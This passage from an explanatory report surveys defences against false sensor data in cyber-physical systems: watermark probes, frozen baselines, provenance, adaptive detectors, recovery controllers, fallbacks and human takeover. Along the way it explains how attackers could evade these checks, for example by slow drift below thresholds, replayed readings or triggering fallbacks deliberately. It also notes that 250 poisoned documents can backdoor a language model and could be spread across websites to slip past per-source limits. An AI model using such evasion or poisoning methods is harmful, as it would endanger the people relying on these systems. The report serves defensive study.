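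*T* = *μ* + 2.5*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation in normal flight. In 20 normal flights these were 0.016 and 0.006, so the threshold would be 0.031.

The researchers tested the measure on a simulated drone running the PX4 autopilot. When they slowly increased a false bias in the motion sensors, the measure gave a warning after about 12 seconds, while a residual-based detector took about 40 seconds and reacted only after the drone had clearly left its course. When they added irregular delays to the control loop instead, the measure gave a warning after about 8 seconds.

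The 12 and 40 seconds come from the paper's introduction. The results section does not repeat the comparison with the residual-based detector, but it reports that the warning for the sensor attack came an average of 6.8 seconds before visible instability. Across both attacks and all types of flight, the lead ranged from 4.9 to 7.3 seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 28-second gap, unless the introduction describes an unusually slow attack. The smaller lead is therefore the safer figure for a designer who has to meet a detection deadline.

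None of the 20 normal flights caused a false alarm, but that is too few flights to show that false alarms are rare. Even if one flight in ten caused a false alarm, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 flights. All the tests were simulated, and none included an attacker who knew about the measure.

Such an attacker could keep the average difference just below the threshold, as the attacker in the earlier drift example stayed below the CUSUM's allowance. The reported state also comes from the autopilot's own sensors and filter, so the method adds only the flight model and the motor commands as evidence. An attacker who can falsify a whole series of reported states so that each follows from the last could defeat the method completely.

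### Probing the system with a secret signal

A defender can disturb the system slightly and check whether the readings respond, instead of waiting for the data to contradict other evidence. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) proposed this method. The controller adds a small random signal, later called a physical watermark, to its commands. The real process responds to the signal, so genuine readings contain a faint trace of it. If an attacker replays an old recording, the readings contain traces of earlier signals that don't match the current one.

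Suppose a controller randomly raises or lowers a pump's speed by a small step before each reading. Let *w* be +1 for a raise and −1 for a cut. A raise increases the measured pressure by 0.5 units and a cut lowers it by 0.5, but noise with a standard deviation of 2 units hides the effect in any single reading. The controller subtracts the pressure it would expect without the speed change from each reading, multiplies the difference by *w*, and averages the results. The average tends towards 0.5 if the readings are genuine. If an attacker is replaying old readings, it tends towards 0, because those readings don't depend on the new speed changes.

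If the alarm sounds when the average is below 0.25, the chance of a wrong result is about 11% after 100 readings and 0.6% after 400. Doubling the size of the probe gives the same 0.6% after 100 readings but disturbs the process twice as much. Mo and Sinopoli treat this disturbance as a necessary drawback of the method, since the controller deliberately runs the process less well than it could.

Collecting 400 readings takes less than seven minutes at one reading per second, which would be fast enough to protect a plant where an attack takes days to destroy the machines. At 20 readings per second it takes 20 seconds, which is too long for the car in the braking example because the car has to order braking within 7.83 seconds.

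A watermark could expose a 21-second loop like Stuxnet's, unless the attacker had also taken over the program that checks for the watermark's echo. It would do little against an attacker who can read the commands and has an accurate model of the process. For example, the simulation used in an illusory attack would reproduce the echo.

The simple version of the test also misses an attacker who adds an error to genuine readings instead of replacing them. If the attacker slowly adds 30 units to the measured pressure, each reading still rises after a raise and falls after a cut, so the average stays near 0.5. A system that uses watermarking therefore still needs a separate test for drift.

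Some sensors can test their own input. If a lidar skips its laser pulse at random moments, it should receive no reflections then, so any signal that arrives must come from another source. But an attacker could evade this test with equipment fast enough to detect each pulse and respond only when there is one.

### Protecting a learned baseline

A baseline that follows recent data needs to be checked against something that doesn't, such as a frozen reference, which is a set of trusted data that later updates can't change. In the earlier example, an attacker raised the tank alarm's running mean from 100 by 0.45 units a day. If engineers keep a copy of the original mean and add a second alarm that sounds when the running mean is more than 15 units away from it, the second alarm sounds on day 34. By then the first alarm accepts readings up to about 125, well below the dangerous level of 140.

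Comparing the feed with a frozen reference also flags legitimate changes, such as a new fuel in a boiler, so someone has to decide whether each change is real. A patient attacker can exploit that decision. If the attacker stops at a mean of 115 and the engineers later carelessly adopt that as their new reference, the mean can rise to 130 before the second alarm sounds. At that mean, a reading of 140 doesn't set off the first alarm. An attacker who poisoned the data before the engineers froze them wouldn't need the engineers to update the reference at all.

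Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping this record cryptographically signed and letting users add entries but not change old ones. If investigators find that a source was malicious, they can use the record to remove everything that source contributed and retrain from a clean copy. The guidance also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file that can be recomputed later to check whether the file has been altered.

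Provenance would also help an agent whose memory holds several copies of one planted claim. If each note records its origin, the software can trace the copies to one tool output and count them as one piece of evidence. However, a false claim can still have a complete record and pass this check if an attacker takes over a trusted supplier or persuades it to publish an error.

The third protection limits how much any one source can influence the baseline. If each source can supply at most 10% of the tank readings, an attacker who controls one of them can move the mean by only about 1.1 units, under the conditions given earlier. The limit depends on authentication, because it is useless if the same attacker can register as ten sources.

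A percentage limit also does little against backdoors in large language models. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. In a collection of 100 million documents, a limit of 0.001% per source would let each source contribute 1,000 documents. A developer would need to set a fixed maximum number of documents per source instead, and an attacker could respond by spreading the 250 documents across many websites.

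## Acting safely while the feed may be false

Independent evidence can arrive late or be inconclusive, and the system has to keep acting in the meantime. It can allow for more error, speed up its alarm when time is short, rebuild its estimate after an alarm, or switch to a safer way of operating. Each of these has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking.

### A margin for a known amount of error

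The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 m/s, needs 43.3 metres to stop and orders braking at a perceived gap of 50 metres. It crashes when an attacker, starting 200 metres from the obstacle, makes the feed overstate the gap by another 2 metres each second. If the designer knows that the error can't grow faster than this, a larger margin solves the problem. The car reaches the last point at which it can order braking after 7.83 seconds, when the error is at most 15.7 metres. It therefore has to order braking at a perceived gap of

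43.3 + 2 × 7.83 = 59 metres

This only just prevents the crash. To keep the original 6.7-metre margin, the car would have to order braking at 65 metres. When the feed is accurate, a car that orders braking at 59 metres stops 15.7 metres short of the obstacle, which is harmless on an empty road but wasteful in heavy traffic.

The margin protects the car only if the error stays within the assumed limit. If the error grows by 5 metres per second, the car with the new setting orders braking 12 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 19 m/s, or 70 km/h. The limit must also cover how long the error can grow, not only how fast. An attack that starts 400 metres away requires a setting of 79 metres, and if the error can keep growing while a car follows a truck for an hour, no setting is large enough.

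A second sensor that the attacker can't reach can limit the error. If the car uses it to correct its distance estimate every three seconds, the error never exceeds 6 metres and the original 50-metre setting is enough. Driving more slowly also helps. At 15 m/s the car needs 26.3 metres to stop, so even under the original attack it stops in time with the original setting, though with less than a metre to spare.

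Sometimes the evidence fits several possible states. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) works out exactly which states remain possible in a linear system when an attacker has corrupted some of its sensors. A controller can then look for an action that is safe in all of them. In the earlier case of four sensors split between 40 and 70 metres, the car can drive as if the gap were 40 metres, which is safe whichever pair is right. The method fails when the possible states require opposite actions. If a car may have either an obstacle close ahead or a truck close behind, it can't choose a braking force that is safe in both cases.

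### Alarms that speed up when time is short

An alarm tells the system to stop relying on a feed, but making it faster usually causes more false alarms. *OT-DETECT* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula for a detector that adds up a score from each reading and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. The chance of missing an attack for *d* readings is at most *δ* if

*d* ≥ (*θh* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *c*

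Here *θ* is a positive number used in the proof, and *c* reflects how strongly each attacked reading raises the score. For example, suppose *θ* is 1 and *δ* is 1%. With a threshold of 5 and a *c* of 0.5, the formula guarantees detection within 20 readings, or one second at 20 readings per second. Doubling the threshold to reduce false alarms raises the limit to 30 readings. If the attack is fainter and *c* is 0.1, the limit at the original threshold is 97 readings, or almost five seconds.

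Detectors that average over a long period have a similar problem. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that they can react slowly to violent attacks close to their threshold and miss some attacks that cause immediate harm.

The deadline-aware detector that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 therefore changes the length of its averaging period, called the detection window. At each control step, it does the following:

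1. It takes the latest state estimate that has left the window without causing an alarm, and treats it as true.
2. From there, it uses reachability analysis to find the last step before the system could become dangerous, which is the deadline.
3. It sets the length of the window to the deadline, up to a fixed maximum.
4. If the window has become shorter, it checks the readings that would otherwise have dropped out unexamined.
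5. It averages the sizes of the residuals in the window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested this on five simulated systems, including an aircraft and a turning vehicle. They attacked each system in three ways, by adding an error to the readings, delaying them or replaying old ones, and ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. They compared the results with those of a fixed-window detector and counted the runs in which the false alarm rate exceeded a set limit.

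| | Adaptive window | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, added error: missed the deadline | 0 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Aircraft, added error: too many false alarms | 73 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Turning vehicle, delayed readings: missed the deadline | 76 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| All runs: missed the deadline | 6% | 75% |
| All runs: too many false alarms | 32% | 15% |

The adaptive detector was much more likely to meet the deadline, but twice as many of its runs had too many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues explain its missed deadlines by saying that those attacks had a negligible effect on the system, but their example is from a case with 3 missed deadlines, not the one with 76.

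In another test of the detector, a small model car was travelling at 4 m/s when an attack added 2.5 m/s to its speed reading. This made the controller slow the car towards the lower safety limit of 2 m/s. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step after the attack began, while a detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised one only after the car's speed had fallen below the limit.

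Akowuah and Kong adjust the allowance of a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test instead. Their detector looks up the right allowance for each deadline in a table prepared in advance. With allowances between 0.2 and 0.8, it missed none of the simulated attacks, so the choice within that range affected only the delay and the number of false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues start from an older estimate, which is safer than starting from the current readings because the attacker has to go unnoticed for a whole window before the false data are trusted. But a slow drift can go unnoticed for that long, and the detector then uses the false estimates to calculate its next deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the window helps only against attacks that the underlying test can detect.

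### Rebuilding the state after an alarm

By the time an alarm sounds, the false readings may have moved the system well away from where it should be. Researchers have studied how to detect attacks much more than how to respond to them. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2021 survey of drone security in which only two of 131 references dealt with responding to an attack, by adding parachutes.

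In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023 and distinguished "shallow" from "deep" recovery methods. In a shallow method, the system keeps its usual controller and only repairs the controller's input, for example by ignoring a faulty sensor, while a deep method switches to a controller built for recovery.

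In 2018, Kong and colleagues proposed a shallow method that saves trusted states and uses a model to calculate the present state from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, added a deadline and a separate recovery controller:

1. During normal operation, the system saves its recent estimates and commands, going back further than the longest expected detection delay.
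2. After an alarm, it discards the estimates recorded since the attack began.
3. It starts from the last trusted state and applies the saved commands to a model, which gives a range of states the system could now be in.
4. It calculates how soon the system could become dangerous.
5. It searches for a sequence of commands that brings the system from any state in that range to a safe target before the deadline, without passing through a dangerous state.

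In the braking example, suppose an alarm sounds after 6 seconds, when the feed shows a gap of 92 metres. The last trusted gap is 200 metres and the car has since travelled 120, so it can calculate the true gap of 80 metres without using the false readings. But if the car wrongly sets the start of the attack at 5 seconds, it starts from the false gap of 110 metres recorded then and calculates a gap of 90. It then brakes 10 metres too late and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

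Recovery therefore depends on knowing when the attack started. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have not yet properly studied how to find the start time, although many recovery methods rely on it. The start of a gradual attack is especially hard to find because the first false readings are almost correct.

The calculation is also much less useful if the obstacle can move. If the car loses trustworthy data about a truck ahead for three seconds, the truck could have braked at 6 m/s² in that time, which would make the gap 27 metres shorter than if the truck had kept its speed. The car has to allow for this, so it may need to brake even if the truck hasn't.

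Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their method on five simulated systems, with three kinds of attack on each, and it recovered the system in all 15 cases. In one case, a turning vehicle had three control steps, or 0.06 seconds, to recover. The new method met that deadline, but Kong and colleagues' earlier one did not. The calculations took between 0.7 and 11 milliseconds, at most 55% of a control step.

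The researchers chose when each attack started and when the alarm sounded, and gave both times to the recovery system. Their guarantee requires a good estimate of the start time, an immediate response to the alarm and a sufficiently accurate model. Even if all three conditions hold, the method may not find a safe sequence of commands.

Later methods were designed to remove some of these limits. *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that makes the recovery smoother and keeps the system at its target afterwards. Another method, listed in the online research archive CPS-VO, replaces the physical model with a neural network that has learned how different sensors' readings change together.

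*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) proposes DeLorean, a system that identifies which sensors are under attack. It then replaces their readings with trusted historical data and continues to use the other sensors.

*Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) also uses the sensors that still work, and extends recovery to nonlinear systems. Its controller plans a sequence of commands, carries out only the first few and then plans again. In a simulated chemical reactor, an attacker falsified the temperature by 30 degrees. The new method brought the reactor back to its target in time whether detection took 0.5, 1.0 or 1.4 seconds. A method that replaced the false readings with predicted ones and kept the usual controller succeeded only when detection took 0.5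 seconds. The methods from 2020 and 2021 failed at all three delays, but they use linear models and the reactor is strongly nonlinear.

These results also come from simulations, and they assume the system knows which sensors are under attack. If it trusts one of those sensors by mistake, it uses the attacker's data to recover.

Zhang, Burbano and colleagues question the guarantees in the earlier work because they assume a fixed limit on disturbances, and a gust of wind or a burst of sensor noise has no fixed maximum. If the designer sets a very high limit to be safe, the calculated deadline may be so early that no sequence of commands can meet it. Their method therefore looks for the commands most likely to bring the system to its target quickly. It always gives an answer, but even the best commands may have a poor chance of working. They tested the method in simulators and on real robotic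 vehicles.

*Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks*, a CySER talk from September 2025, listed as an open question how to keep a system safe and stable if its context switches during recovery.

All these methods begin with an alarm, so they do nothing against an attack that never triggers one. *Fail-Safe* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. Lu and colleagues describe an approach that calculates the most harm a hidden attack could do and issues a cautious warning before the system could become dangerous, even if the detector has found nothing. The system then has to react to each warning, although there is usually no danger.

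### Fallback actions and their abuse

A recovery method needs a safe target, and the right one depends on the situation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, false data make a car swerve towards oncoming traffic. The car could return to its lane, but another car is close behind. If the road has a shoulder, pulling onto it is better because this also avoids a collision from behind.

| Fallback | Where it works well | Where it can be dangerous |
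|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A car on a quiet road | In fast traffic, or in an aircraft close to its minimum flying speed |
| Stop | A warehouse robot | In a motorway lane, and impossible for an aeroplane in flight |
| Hold the current position or setting | A steady industrial process | In a drone whose position data are false, or a process that is already overheating |
| Hand over to a person | A decision that can wait for hours | A danger only seconds away |

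Software agents have the same problem. An agent that pays invoices can hold a suspicious payment until someone has phoned the supplier, which usually delays the payment by a day. The agent in the online-shop example can't safely wait, because the disk keeps filling.

Li, Wang and Zhang make a similar point about defences against software attacks in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. These defences usually crash the program when they detect a violation, which protects the data but leaves the machine without a controller. In a system that has to react within a fixed time, the crash can cause the physical harm that the defence was meant to prevent.

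Fallbacks also give attackers a new target, because someone who wants a car to stop can set off the alarm deliberately instead of avoiding it. A crude false signal is enough, and a more sensitive detector is easier to trigger. An attacker could block a junction by stopping several self-driving cars there, or keep a factory closed by repeatedly triggering its safety shutdown. Operators may then disable the alarm, as drivers may after repeated phantom braking.

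A designer can limit this abuse by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s adds only 17 seconds to each kilometre, so a car can slow down on a weak suspicion and stop only when a second, independent source confirms the problem. Waiting for confirmation gives a real attack more time to work, so slowing down has to postpone the last moment at which the car can stop safely by at least as long as the confirmation takes.

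The fallback must also work without the suspect feed. A car that steers by a false position while stopping may still leave the road, as in the tests of the lane-based check. A drone told to hover may fly away from its real position if it relies on a false one.

### When a person takes over

Handing over control takes time that the driver may not have. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control when nothing was urgent. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 38 metres in the shortest of those times and 514 metres in the longest.

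The braking example allowed a driver two seconds, close to the fastest of these times. With the slowest time, the alarm would have to come almost 18 seconds before the attack began. Drivers tend to react faster in an emergency, so the longest times probably overstate the delay when the danger is obvious. But if an attacker hides the danger, the driver has no reason to hurry.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts a safe stop. At 20 m/s, the car covers 200 metres in that time, the entire distance in the example. The car must therefore still be able to avoid the collision without the driver's help until the driver responds.

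Some systems refer only especially risky decisions to a person. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, measure this risk with a "safety margin", the number of mistakes an AI system can make before its expected loss becomes serious. To calculate it, they run simulations in which the system acts at random for a number of steps and measure how much worse it does. The simulations are slow, so they run them in advance and use a quick approximation during operation. In the video game *Beamrider*, a person who checked only the 5% of moments with the smallest margins could have prevented 47% of the AI's losses.

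The method uses a person's limited time well, but a false feed can defeat it. If an attacker makes a truck appear 70 metres away when it is 40 metres away, the system overestimates its margin and may not ask for help. Woods and colleagues mainly have in mind decisions that take hours or days, which give people time to look for other evidence.

Even a person who responds immediately may not notice the attack. A driver can look through the windscreen and see that the truck is closer than the display shows. A remote operator who has only the car's falsified data will probably reach the same wrong conclusion as the car. A false position misled the yacht's crew in the same way in the 2013 demonstration. To be a safeguard, the operator needs a source of information that the attacker doesn't control, enough time to check it and the authority to act on it.

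### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model fail.

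These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under the laws for those vehicles.

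For cars, the more immediate duties come from UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take measures against them, monitor attacks and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests before approval. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite navigation messages.

Neither Article 15 nor Regulation 155 specifically requires a test against gradual attacks. A manufacturer whose risk assessment identifies slow drift as a threat should test for it, but the rules don't specify how fast the error should grow, how long the attack should last or how soon the system must respond. A manufacturer could therefore test only sudden jumps in position, which are much easier to detect. A more useful test would increase the error at several different rates and record whether the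 vehicle responded while it could still do so safely.
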